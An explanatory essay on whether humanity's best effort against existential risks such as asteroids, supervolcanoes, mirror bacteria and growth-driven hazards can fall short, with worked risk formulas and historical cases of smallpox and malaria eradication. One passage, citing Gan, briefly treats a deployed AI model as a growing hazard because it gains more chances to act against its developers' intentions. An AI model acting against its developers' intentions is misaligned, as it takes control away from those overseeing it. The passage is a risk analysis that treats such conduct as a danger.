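# Can humanity's best effort against an existential risk fall short?

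## What would it mean for humanity's best effort to be enough?

An existential risk is the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Researchers discuss asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as possible causes. People can work against most of these threats through research, treaties, regulation or physical defences. This work may greatly lower the risk and still leave one that few people would knowingly accept. Whether effort helps, whether it is enough, and whether one more contribution matters are separate questions, and answering one often settles very little about the others.

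### Existential risk and the response to it

The wider term "global catastrophic risk" includes disasters that humanity would survive, and it has no agreed threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research on extinction, lists proposals that range from 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of damage, to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The Black Death may have reached the highest of these. In *The Precipice* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), an interview about his book of the same name, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord says the plague killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten worldwide. Civilisation did not collapse, so the plague was a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

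For humanity to go extinct, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to fall short. The chance of extinction therefore depends partly on how people respond, so an estimate of it means little unless we know what response it assumes.

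The two levels of response that matter most are best effort and expected effort. Best effort is the largest and best-directed response humanity could organise, given its knowledge, institutions and time. Expected effort is the response that is likely to happen. In the preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees gives one reason why the two differ. Politicians prepare for floods and terrorist attacks because these are local and likely to come soon, but they have little incentive to deal with global threats that will probably not arrive while they hold office. Rees also thinks the world would have coped far better with COVID-19 if there had been more international planning. Expected effort fell short of best effort there, even though the disaster was nowhere near existential and governments already knew about the risk of pandemics.

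The definition depends heavily on the words "given its knowledge, institutions and time". A perfectly united species with unlimited time could perhaps handle almost anything, so the question of whether its best is good enough would hardly arise. If we instead treat every habit of present-day politics as fixed, best effort is the same as expected effort. The useful meaning lies between these extremes and allows for budgets, laws and agreements that do not exist yet but that existing governments could bring about. People will disagree about what governments could bring about, and some disputes about whether a danger is "beyond anyone's reach" are really about this.

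Residual risk is the risk that remains under the best effort. Disaster planners use the term slightly more loosely. *Disaster risk* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, applies it to whatever risk remains once effective measures are in place, and adds that societies must maintain emergency services and the capacity to recover to deal with it. A town behind a flood wall, for example, still needs boats and insurance. An existential catastrophe allows no such recovery, because either nobody survives or the survivors cannot restore what was lost. Any refuge or food stockpile that could keep a disaster from becoming an existential catastrophe already counts as part of the best effort.

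Marginal impact is the change in risk caused by one more unit of work, compared with what would have happened without it. Ord uses two pieces of good news about the climate to show the difference between reducing a risk and lowering the estimate of it. People have cut emissions below the path they would otherwise have taken, which reduced the risk. Scientists have also found evidence that temperatures will respond less strongly to emissions than they had feared, which lowered the estimate without changing the risk itself. Such research can still have an impact if people use it to direct their work better, but the fall in the estimate doesn't measure that impact.

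### Three meanings of "mitigate"

The claim that humanity can mitigate a risk may mean only that people can lower it somewhat. Nearly any useful work meets this standard.

A more demanding meaning of "enough" is that the effort brings the risk below an accepted level. Engineers choose a level of risk to tolerate, often from a building code, and derive from it the measures a structure needs. According to UNDRR, the accepted level depends on social, economic, political, cultural, technical and environmental conditions. Nothing like a building code exists for existential risk, though people have begun to propose numbers. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has suggested that each leading AI company should be allowed at most, for example, a 1 percent existential risk per month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, takes up this suggestion.

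In the most demanding sense, humanity's best effort is enough only if it achieves existential security, Ord's long-run goal, which *What is existential security* quotes as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low".

If a government has mitigated a threat only in the weakest of these three senses, it and its critics can honestly disagree about whether the threat has been mitigated. "Enough" has a definite meaning only once someone specifies how low the risk must be and how long it must stay there.

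### How small risks add up

The period matters because risk accumulates. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of an engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, compares this rate to a car's speedometer reading, which describes the present moment and may be different the next. The rate covers only survivors, so a pump that has already failed is left out of later calculations of the pumps' failure rate.

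Cumulative risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in a whole period. To get from one to the other, add up the hazard over the period and call the sum H. The cumulative risk P is then

$$P = 1 - \exp(-H)$$

where exp(−H) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H, and stands for the chance of getting through the whole period safely.

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, the sum H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The chance of survival is exp(−0.12), or about 0.887, so the cumulative risk is about 11.3 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if humanity survived the earlier months. The difference is tiny over one year, but over ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2 and the cumulative risk is about 70 percent, whereas adding the monthly risks would give an impossible 120 percent.

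A monthly cap of 1 percent thus looks much less strict over a year. Because the proposed cap applies to each company, three companies that all ran at the limit for a year would bring H to 0.36 and the cumulative risk to about 30 percent.

A late improvement can't reduce the risk from the months before it. If safety work halves the hazard from 1 to 0.5 percent a month from July onwards, the same sum gives H = 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09 for the year, and the risk is still close to 9 percent.

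All of this is hard to apply to humanity. Nineteenth-century insurers developed the method, and they had plenty of shipwrecks and deaths to count. NIST notes that the precision of a failure rate depends on the number of failures observed, not on the number of units watched. Humanity is a single unit that has not failed, so its hazard rates have to come from indirect evidence, models and expert judgement. The formula adds these rates correctly, but adding them does not make the estimates more accurate.

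### Risks of waiting and risks of advancing

An old tree leaning over a house poses a state risk, a risk that builds up with time spent in a dangerous situation. It could fall on any windy night, so the longer the owners leave it, the more likely it is to fall. Felling the tree is a step risk, because the danger comes from the job itself and is about the same whether the crew arrives in May or June.

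The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between these two kinds of risk to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and counts most natural threats as state risks. For example, asteroids are more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects them. Existential step risks, which some authors call transition risks, come with the move to new technologies, whether that move is fast or slow.

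Delay adds to a state risk, and it reduces a step risk only if people use the time to prepare. The owners of the tree could use a delay to find a better crew, but the tree might fall in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes this trade-off for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A later arrival gives researchers longer to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, but the risk from natural disasters and other technologies accumulates while they work.

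That paper treats superintelligence as one step, after which the total risk stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system can prevent any others. Gan distinguishes the step hazard of training a stronger model from the state hazard of having a model in use, which accumulates because each further month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Mountaineers similarly face a danger from each stretch they climb and another from each day they spend high up. Both kinds of hazard are added into the same sum H. On this account, slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so the step hazard is unchanged and the state hazard grows. Extra time lowers the total risk only if the safety work done in it reduces the risk by more than the delay adds.

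### One threat, three numbers

Suppose a hypothetical threat has a 40 percent chance of destroying humanity over the coming century if nobody acts. The chance falls to 25 percent with the effort humanity is expected to make, and to 10 percent with its best effort.

| Response | Cumulative risk | Summed hazard H |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 40% | 0.51 |
| Expected effort | 25% | 0.29 |
| Best effort | 10% | 0.11 |

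The best effort removes three quarters of the risk, lowering it from 40 percent to 10. If a hundred worlds faced this threat, the best effort would save thirty of the forty that would otherwise perish, and the ten still lost would be the residual risk. If the accepted level were 1 percent, the residual risk would be ten times too high. Reaching that level would take a larger proportional cut than the best effort achieved. Going from 40 percent to 10 means cutting the summed hazard to about a fifth, while going from 10 percent to 1 means cutting what is left to less than a tenth.

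In this example, moving from expected to best effort would save another fifteen worlds in the hundred, so someone who learned only that the best effort will fall short would be disastrously wrong to conclude that effort is pointless. The example also shows how two people can quote very different probabilities for the same threat without disagreeing, if one assumes no effort and the other assumes expected effort. It is easy to confuse the two figures in published estimates, including those for AI.

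None of the three numbers gives the value of one more unit of work. Suppose the expected effort is 1,000 research teams, the best effort is 3,000, and the extra 2,000 teams lower the risk by 15 percentage points, an average of 0.0075 points each. Team number 1,001 could lower the risk by much more than this average if the most useful open problems are easy to find and it takes one of them. But if the defence is something like a warning network that works only when complete, and completing it takes 2,500 teams, one team added to the first thousand changes nothing unless enough others follow. The team may also do essential work that another group would have finished a month later, in which case it adds little to what would have happened anyway.

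Humanity's best effort is both larger and better directed than its expected effort. Some of those 15 points may come from moving the existing 1,000 teams onto different problems, and adding one more team to the present mix would capture none of that gain. Conversely, even if the best effort could lower a risk only from 40 to 38 percent, one cheap project might achieve most of that reduction.

### Four ways a best effort can fail

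A problem cannot be solved if no amount of work humans could do would remove the danger. It cannot be solved in time if a solution is achievable but would take longer to find or build than the time available. Coordination fails if people know what to do and have time to do it, but too few act. The work is misdirected if people act together and in time, but on what turns out to be the wrong danger or with the wrong method.

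ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that some potential catastrophes are so large that humans could not at present avoid them or defend against them. "At present" leaves open how many of these are insoluble and how many humanity could solve if it had time to develop better technology.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to expand a risky technology, notes that protective measures such as new laws, vaccines and AI safety research take time to develop. Its model allows for harms that become harder to repair as a technology spreads. If so, rapid expansion leaves less time for protective work and also reduces how much that work achieves each month.

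Ord stresses the obstacle of coordination. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that managing dangerous technology would not be that hard if it were a "single player game", because humanity could develop its powers more carefully and invest heavily in institutions. But if one country holds back, others may run ahead and create a similar risk. Best effort takes institutions as given, so some countries or companies may remain outside even the best response humanity could organise.

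Misdirected work is the hardest failure to notice because everyone involved is still working hard. Beard and colleagues recount that the World Economic Forum's survey of global risks put terrorism and an influenza pandemic at the top in 2006, while in 2022 its respondents named five environmental threats as the most critical over ten years. Neither list was necessarily wrong, since the world also changed. But the editors are concerned with what leaders ought to worry about, and both lists record only what leaders did worry about.

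More money would have different effects in these cases. If no solution exists, it won't help find one. If the problem is a deadline, it helps to the extent that more people can work in parallel, but some research has to be done in sequence however many people join. If a country refuses to sign a treaty, more money will do little unless it pays for inspections or incentives that persuade the country to sign. If the work has the wrong target, a small study of where the danger lies could achieve more than doubling the budget. People in the middle of the effort may not know which case they are in, because after ten years without a solution, a problem that needs another thirty looks much like one that has no solution.

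## Which threats can a best effort stop, and which can it not?

People know fairly well how much they can do about a few threats. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many they have missed. Health officials have tried to eradicate several human diseases, and anyone can compare the results. The stage at which people can step in varies widely among these threats.

### Three layers of defence

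Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. If one starts anyway, response can keep it from reaching a global scale. Resilience is what allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. Humanity dies out only if all three layers fail, so the probability of extinction from a given threat is

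$$p = c \times g \times e$$

where c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e is the chance that it ends in extinction once it is global.

Suppose a virus has a 20 percent chance of causing an outbreak this century (c), a 30 percent chance of then spreading worldwide despite the response, and a 10 percent chance of ending humanity if it does (e). Then p is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent. Halving any one of the three numbers halves p, but equal cuts in percentage points have different effects. Taking five points off c lowers p by 0.15 points, while taking five points off e lowers it by 0.3. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest asking how many times people could halve each factor. This rule matters later for dividing money between types of work.

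A factor close to 1 is often the hardest to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 1 and an emergency response can do little to lower it. Effort against asteroids has to go into preventing the impact or surviving it.

The formula covers extinction only, so other existential catastrophes would need a separate calculation.

### Asteroids and comets

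Preventing an impact starts with finding the asteroid. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to look for all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough for an impact to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, some 20 percent of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). By August 2025 they had found 874, and NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) estimates that 50 remain to be found, so the survey is about 95 percent complete. Their size helped, because the largest asteroids are the easiest to spot, according to the European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*.

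The search for smaller asteroids is less than half done. NASA lists 11,373 known asteroids larger than 140 metres and estimates that about 14,000 are still missing, so astronomers have found roughly 45 percent. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the share at about 40 percent in a talk covered by The Washington Times (2026). For asteroids between 100 and 300 metres, the share is only about 30 percent, according to the news site The Watchers. An asteroid of this size could destroy a city or devastate a region, but it would not threaten the species. NASA knows of none above 140 metres with a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years, but it cannot assess the ones nobody has found.

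Congress has told NASA to find 90 percent of the asteroids above 140 metres, and the agency is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to do it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that funding constraints delayed the projected launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. A best effort would presumably have launched the telescope sooner. After launch, it would need 10 to 12 years to reach the 90 percent target.

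So far these surveys, like the climate research that Ord describes, have mostly lowered the estimate of the risk. To lower the risk itself, someone would have to deflect an asteroid that was going to hit Earth.

NASA has shown that a spacecraft can deflect an asteroid. In 2022 it steered DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, a harmless moonlet about 150 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid. The collision changed the moonlet's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, which shortened its orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes.

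A push that small needs years to take effect. To turn a direct hit into a miss, it has to shift the asteroid by about one Earth radius, or 6,400 kilometres, before the asteroid arrives. A push along the direction of travel makes every lap around the Sun slightly longer or shorter, and over several laps the shift d grows to roughly

$$d \approx 3 \times \Delta v \times t$$

where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time left. With DART's 2.7 millimetres per second, a shift of one Earth radius takes about 25 years. A spacecraft ten times as heavy, hitting an asteroid the size of Dimorphos at the same speed, would need about two and a half years. People would also have to build the spacecraft and fly it there, and NASA began DART's preliminary design five years before the impact. For an asteroid of this size, ten years' warning would probably be enough and two years probably would not. A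 larger one needs more time or a much bigger push, since an asteroid twice as wide is eight times as heavy.

No such spacecraft is ready, and space officials say humanity currently has no way to deflect an asteroid, according to The Washington Times. The method works, so expected effort differs from best effort here mainly in preparation.

Large comets are harder to stop. Many spend nearly all their time far beyond the planets, where telescopes cannot see them, and come into view only on their way in. Astronomers discovered Comet NEOWISE, which is about five kilometres across, in March 2020, and it passed the Earth at a safe distance that July. Suppose a similar comet were on course to hit and, very generously, that a spacecraft could push it on the day of its discovery. With four months left, the comet would not complete an orbit, so the formula's factor of three would not apply. The necessary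 change in speed is 6,400 kilometres divided by four months, or about 60 centimetres per second. This is more than 200 times what DART achieved, and the comet would be thousands of times as heavy as Dimorphos, so deflecting it would take over a million times DART's push.

A nuclear explosion could deliver far more energy than a collision, but nobody has tested one on a comet or an asteroid, and the device would still have to get there within weeks. Present methods would probably fail. The problem is a lack of time, so telescopes that could see such comets years earlier would improve the odds, as would an interceptor already waiting in space. Until somebody builds them, the remaining hope is to survive the impact.

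### An eruption that nobody can prevent

No existing technology can prevent a very large volcanic eruption. Volcanologists have no equivalent of the small push that can deflect an asteroid, and the magma collects kilometres underground in volumes too large to drain or cool. Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, erupted more than 2,000 cubic kilometres of magma about 74,000 years ago.

For people far from the volcano, the main danger is hunger. Sulphur from the eruption forms a haze high in the atmosphere that dims the sunlight and cools the ground. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, was far smaller than Toba's, but it had this effect, and crops failed the next summer in parts of Europe and North America.

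In the formula, c is then fixed, so only work that lowers g or e is useful. Volcanologists can watch for signs of an eruption so that governments can evacuate the surrounding area. Countries can store food, plan how to ration and trade it, and prepare to grow cold-tolerant crops or make food without sunlight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that some people already live in isolation for months at a time or keep several years' worth of food. Self-sufficient shelters would add to their number.

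Humans survived Toba with stone tools, which suggests that e is low for an eruption of that size. Their survival is weaker evidence that today's civilisation, with eight billion people to feed, would survive several failed harvests. The best effort can't stop the eruption, but the residual risk of extinction may still be small.

### Mirror bacteria

People can entirely prevent the threat from mirror bacteria by not making them, but could probably do very little once the bacteria had spread.

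Many of the molecules of life could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. None exists, and none could evolve from existing life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warns that if scientists created one, it might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through many ecosystems. The 38 authors include researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group were at first sceptical of the danger. They describe their analysis as uncertain and ask other scientists to look for flaws in it.

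Adamala and colleagues think medicines and resistant crops are very unlikely to be enough against mirror bacteria, mainly because of scale. These countermeasures could protect some people and some farmland, but nobody can treat every forest, river and wild animal, and the bacteria would keep evolving and diversifying in untreated places. The researchers still support work on countermeasures as a fallback, provided that nobody makes mirror bacteria in the process.

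They don't trust containment either. Scientists could design mirror bacteria to depend on a substance not found in nature, so that any that escaped would die. But evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard, and accidents happen even in high-security laboratories. Even if a strain were perfectly safe, other people could remove its safeguards or repeat the work without them. The authors see only limited benefits to weigh against these risks, because useful mirror molecules, such as possible long-lasting medicines, can be made in other ways.

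They recommend that governments and institutions not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that regulators control some of the enabling technologies. Most related research could continue, including work on mirror molecules as medicines.

If response and resilience each had a 90 percent chance of failing, p would be 0.81 × c, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on prevention. Unlike with the volcano, the best effort could in principle bring the risk close to zero. But the rule must hold in every country for as long as anyone is able to break it, which is the coordination problem Ord stresses.

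There is at least time to organise. Adamala and colleagues judge that the ability to create mirror life is probably a decade or more away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard, and quotes Jack Szostak, one of Adamala's co-authors, as saying that mirror life is probably still quite far off. The group planned meetings from 2025 to present its findings to other scientists, with the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore among the hosts. Researchers would give up little if a ban were agreed in this period, since nobody yet has a product or a laboratory strain.

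### When the layers fail together

The three-layer formula can mislead people who estimate each layer separately. It is exact only if g and e are conditional probabilities. For example, g must be the chance that the response fails in a world where prevention has already failed, and such a world may well be worse off than usual.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the world is at peace and a 20 percent chance that it is in a major war, and that each of the three layers is much more likely to fail during the war.

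| State of the world | Chance of this state | Chance that each layer fails | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 80% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Major war | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Average | | 18% | 2.6% |

The true risk is more than four times the figure of about 0.6 percent that an analyst would get by knowing only that each of the three layers fails 18 percent of the time and multiplying those rates. Almost all of the risk comes from the war, so cutting the chance of war from 20 to 10 percent would nearly halve the total, even if the defences stayed the same.

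Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors. A regional war can make countries less willing to cooperate against other threats. Growing specialisation and dependence on trade may weaken resilience, because fewer places could feed and supply themselves if they were cut off. One catastrophe can also leave humanity too weak to survive the next. The paper's small-scale example is the deadliest accident in aviation history. Two aircraft collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert. The diverted planes crowded the taxiways, so the pilots could not use the routes that normally keep taxiing aircraft away from those taking off.

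An intelligent enemy could cause such a joint failure deliberately. People hiding in a shelter may be safe from a virus that spreads by chance, but someone who wants to kill everyone can look for the shelter. Defences can also interfere with each other. Travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay the research that would make the disease survivable. The paper's formula omits these interactions, and the paper leaves open whether the next unit of work should go to a particular threat or to the conditions that make every threat worse.

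### Smallpox and malaria

No worldwide defence has been tested against any of these threats. The World Health Organization (WHO) did run global campaigns against smallpox and malaria, which were killing people every day, but it eradicated only smallpox.

A smallpox vaccine existed for more than 175 years before the disease disappeared. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member countries vote, adopted global eradication as a goal in 1959 but set aside almost no money for it, and little happened in most countries. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, records that before 1967 WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working specifically on smallpox eradication. In 1966 the Assembly very narrowly approved a special budget, and an intensified programme began the next January. At that time, 10 to 15 million people a year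 were catching smallpox and perhaps 1.5 to 2 million were dying of it. The last natural outbreak was in Somalia in October 1977, and in May 1980 the Assembly endorsed the finding that smallpox had been eradicated.

From 1967 to 1979, the smallpox eradication programme cost $98 million in international funding and about $200 million from the affected countries. Smallpox had been costing the world more than $1.35 billion a year.

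The biology of smallpox made it unusually feasible to eradicate. The virus infected only humans, so it could not persist in wild animals and spread back to people. Survivors were immune, nearly always for life, and did not remain carriers. Health workers could easily recognise the rash, and people without symptoms did not pass the disease on. One dose of a heat-stable vaccine gave long protection. *Lessons and Benefits* describes this combination as unique among human infections.

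The programme's staff also improved their methods as they worked. WHO at first asked countries to vaccinate at least 80 percent of their people. Field teams then learned that they could stop transmission more efficiently by finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating around it, and WHO changed its advice. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019), a comparison of the two diseases, reports that when WHO's new smallpox unit tested vaccine from producers around the world, fewer than a tenth of the samples were acceptable. By 1976, 96 percent of batches met the standard.

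Even so, success was not assured. WHO's Director-General reportedly wanted an American to run the programme so that Americans would get the blame when it failed. *Lessons and Benefits* reports that several national programmes came close to failure, and that lucky political developments often determined the outcome.

The Assembly launched the malaria programme in 1955. Governments and agencies spent an estimated $1.4 billion on it between 1957 and 1967, nearly five times what the whole intensified smallpox programme would cost. It relied on DDT, an insecticide that stays active for months on the walls of houses and kills the mosquitoes that rest there. It worked well at first. In the Venezuelan states with good records, deaths from malaria fell from 173 to 2 per 100,000 people within a few years.

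Malaria was the harder target. Campaigns against it had to repeat their treatments for years because no vaccine gave lasting protection. Mosquitoes resistant to DDT had already appeared in Greece in 1951, which the programme's supporters took as a reason to act quickly, before the insecticide stopped working. By 1960 scientists had also confirmed that the parasite could resist chloroquine, a main drug against it. Mosquitoes bred all year round in much of tropical Africa, and although the programme aimed for global eradication, from the start it left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, including some of the worst-affected places on Earth.

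The way the campaign was organised made these difficulties worse. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, write that its planners assumed they already knew everything they needed to know, treated further research as superfluous and expected every country to follow the same detailed plan. Experienced malaria scientists who wanted to adapt the plan came to be seen as a nuisance. In *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, another chapter of WHO's history, one of these scientists, Wilbur Downs, recalls telling a meeting in Mexico that the clay in mud walls was breaking down the DDT. The campaign's leading advocate took him by the neck and shook him, and Downs's research project closed soon afterwards.

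The United States, which had provided more than 85 percent of the malaria programme's special account, stopped contributing to it in 1963. Sri Lanka, once a model for the campaign, suffered a large epidemic in 1968 and 1969. In 1969 the World Health Assembly kept eradication as the ultimate goal but abandoned the attempt to achieve it rapidly everywhere, and accepted long-term control where eradication was not yet feasible. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* explains that eliminating malaria in Africa was impossible with the tools of the time.

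*The Global Health System* credits the campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them islands or relatively rich. A great deal of effort helped many people but was not enough to reach the goal.

Biology made malaria harder to eradicate than smallpox, and this probably explains most of the difference between the two results. But the malaria programme also fell well short of a best effort, since it neglected research and ignored warnings from the field. Its failure shows that this campaign could not eradicate malaria by 1969. It is much less certain whether a better-directed one could have done so, perhaps over several more decades. Cohen makes the related point that nobody knew smallpox eradication was feasible until it had happened.

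### Threats that allow no second try

The campaigns against smallpox and malaria could continue after failing. Smallpox vaccination had fallen short for a century and a half before 1967, and the eradication effort of 1959 to 1966 achieved little, but people survived each failure and could study it. The smallpox programme's staff learned from the malaria campaign's mistakes while that campaign was still running, and made research and local adaptation part of their own work. With millions of cases a year, they could also see quickly whether a change of method was helping. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to try again, and there may be no smaller failures beforehand to learn from.

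If the smallpox programme had been allowed only one attempt, the one that began in 1959, it would count as a failure. We therefore can't infer from its eventual success how likely people are to succeed at a comparable task on the first attempt. That success does show that rival governments can cooperate for a decade against a common danger, and that a modest budget can achieve a lot when the tools are good.

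People can rehearse their response to some threats. NASA could practise on the asteroid Dimorphos because it was never going to hit the Earth, and engineers can improve the next spacecraft using what they learned. Governments can test a food plan in a mild crop failure. Nobody can safely rehearse the release of a mirror bacterium, because making the bacterium would itself create the danger.

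## Can economic growth create risks that no amount of safety spending controls?

People can plan a separate defence against each of asteroids, eruptions and mirror bacteria. The dangers from economic growth may be harder to defend against, because growth could keep producing new ones for as long as it lasts. But growth also pays for vaccines, inspectors and safer laboratories. Several economists have tried to work out when this protection can keep up with the dangers.

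### Consumption and safety

The best-known model comes from Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. People in it produce two kinds of goods. Consumption goods improve life but can also make it more dangerous, since higher consumption may mean more carbon emissions, more powerful AI or more hazardous biotechnology. Safety goods, such as laboratory protection and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, make a catastrophe less likely. The hazard rate δ is

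$$\delta = k \times C^{\varepsilon} \times H^{-\beta}$$

where k is a constant, C is the world's total consumption and H is its total stock of safety goods (not the summed hazard, which had the same letter earlier). One percent more consumption raises the hazard by about ε percent, and one percent more safety lowers it by about β percent.

Aschenbrenner uses totals rather than per-person figures because the climate responds to total emissions, and the chance that an engineered microbe escapes depends on the total amount of dangerous laboratory work. A larger world economy can therefore be riskier even if nobody is richer.

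The model covers only the risk that humanity destroys itself, not natural threats. The chance that this never happens is exp(−S), where S is the hazard summed over all future time, so lasting survival is possible only if that sum is finite. If the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. If it starts at 0.1 percent and shrinks by 1 percent a year, the sum never exceeds 0.1, and the chance of lasting survival is about 90 percent.

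### A fixed share for safety

If society always assigns the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, consumption and safety grow at the same rate in the long run. The outcome then depends only on which exponent is larger, ε or β. If ε is below β, growth drives the hazard towards zero and humanity has a chance of lasting survival. If ε is above β, the hazard rises without limit. If the two are equal, the hazard stays constant, which is also eventually fatal.

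For example, if ε is 0.6 and β is 0.4, doubling both C and H multiplies the hazard by 2^0.6 × 2^−0.4 = 2^0.2, an increase of about 15 percent. After ten doublings, the economy is about a thousand times as large and the hazard is four times as high.

Each time consumption doubles, safety has to grow by a factor of 2^(0.6/0.4), or about 2.8, to keep the hazard constant. Over ten doublings, it would have to grow almost 33,000-fold. Keeping a fixed share of people working on safety can't achieve this, so society would have to keep moving people from producing consumer goods into safety work.

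### Why the risk might rise and then fall

As people grow richer, they will give up more consumption for the same reduction in danger, because a second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, but death would still take away everything. Economists use an exponent, γ (gamma), to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling someone's consumption halves the benefit of one more dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

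Aschenbrenner next lets a single planner for the whole world choose the share, instead of keeping it fixed. The planner is impatient and gives no special weight to distant generations. If γ is above 1 and ε exceeds β only moderately, the planner moves people into safety work fast enough for the hazard to fall towards zero. The share of people producing consumption goods also shrinks towards zero, although better technology still lets consumption per person grow slowly. If γ is 1 or less and ε exceeds β, the planner moves people too slowly, so the hazard settles at some level above zero and catastrophe eventually occurs.

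Even with a high γ, the hazard rises before it falls. While people are poor and the hazard is low, giving up consumption hurts them a lot and protects them little, so almost everyone produces consumption goods and the hazard climbs. It keeps climbing for a time after people start moving into safety work, because economic growth still raises it more than the extra safety work lowers it. Economists call a curve that rises and then falls like this a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one for pollution, which can get worse as a country industrialises and improve once its people can afford to clean up.

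Aschenbrenner simulated such a path with ε at 0.4, β at 0.3, and a present-day hazard of 0.1 percent a year. In the simulation, about 95 percent of workers are in the consumption sector today, and the hazard is still rising. He offers it as an illustration, because many of the values are unknown. But it gives an economic reason for the astronomer Carl Sagan's idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils" that it could leave behind.

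### When moving everyone is not enough

If ε is too far above β, even a planner who moves nearly everyone into safety fails. In this model, a growing population supplies the scientists who keep technology advancing. Let r be the long-run growth in output per person that research produces for each 1 percent of population growth. Suppose the population grows by 1 percent a year, nearly everyone works on safety, and consumption per person only holds steady. The larger population needs more consumption and produces more safety, and together these raise the hazard by ε − β percent a year. New safety ideas lower it by at most β × r percent. Catastrophe is therefore unavoidable if

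$$\frac{\varepsilon - \beta}{\beta} > r$$

and an exact tie is fatal too.

Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range for r of 0.5 to 2. With ε at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the left side is 0.5, so humanity could survive at every value in the range except the lowest. But it might not be very safe. If r is 1 and γ is 1.5, total safety grows by 2 percent a year and total consumption by about 1.2 percent under the model's long-run formulas. The hazard then falls by only 0.09 percent a year and takes about 760 years to halve. With ε at 0.9 and β at 0.3, the left side is 2, and no r in the range is high enough.

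Stopping growth would not solve the problem. With a constant population, safety technology in the model eventually stops improving, so the hazard stays at the same level and the catastrophe still happens. People could contain the hazard by consuming less every year forever, but life would eventually become so miserable that they would prefer extinction. The result holds however patient the planner is, so in this model humanity's best effort falls short even when the whole world acts together.

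### Why stopping is not safe

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their version, technology advances at a given rate that no longer depends on population, and society decides how much of its potential consumption to give up for safety. The hazard rises with the level of technology, with exponent a, and with the share of potential consumption that people keep, with exponent b.

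Some parameter values still make catastrophe unavoidable. If b is no larger than a, the hazard would not fall even if people put all the gains from new technology into safety. If b is larger than a, the planner's choices give humanity a chance of lasting survival only when γ is above 1. In a simulation with a at 1 and b at 2, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of lasting survival is roughly 65 percent.

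The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* puts more weight on what happens if growth stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stagnation isn't safe if any dangerous technology already exists, although a growing literature on the trade-off between technology and survival treats it as perfectly safe. Governments would still have their nuclear weapons if nobody ever invented anything again, and the state risk from those weapons would keep adding up. The growth rate that minimises cumulative risk is therefore typically above zero, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth reduces cumulative risk as well as making people richer.

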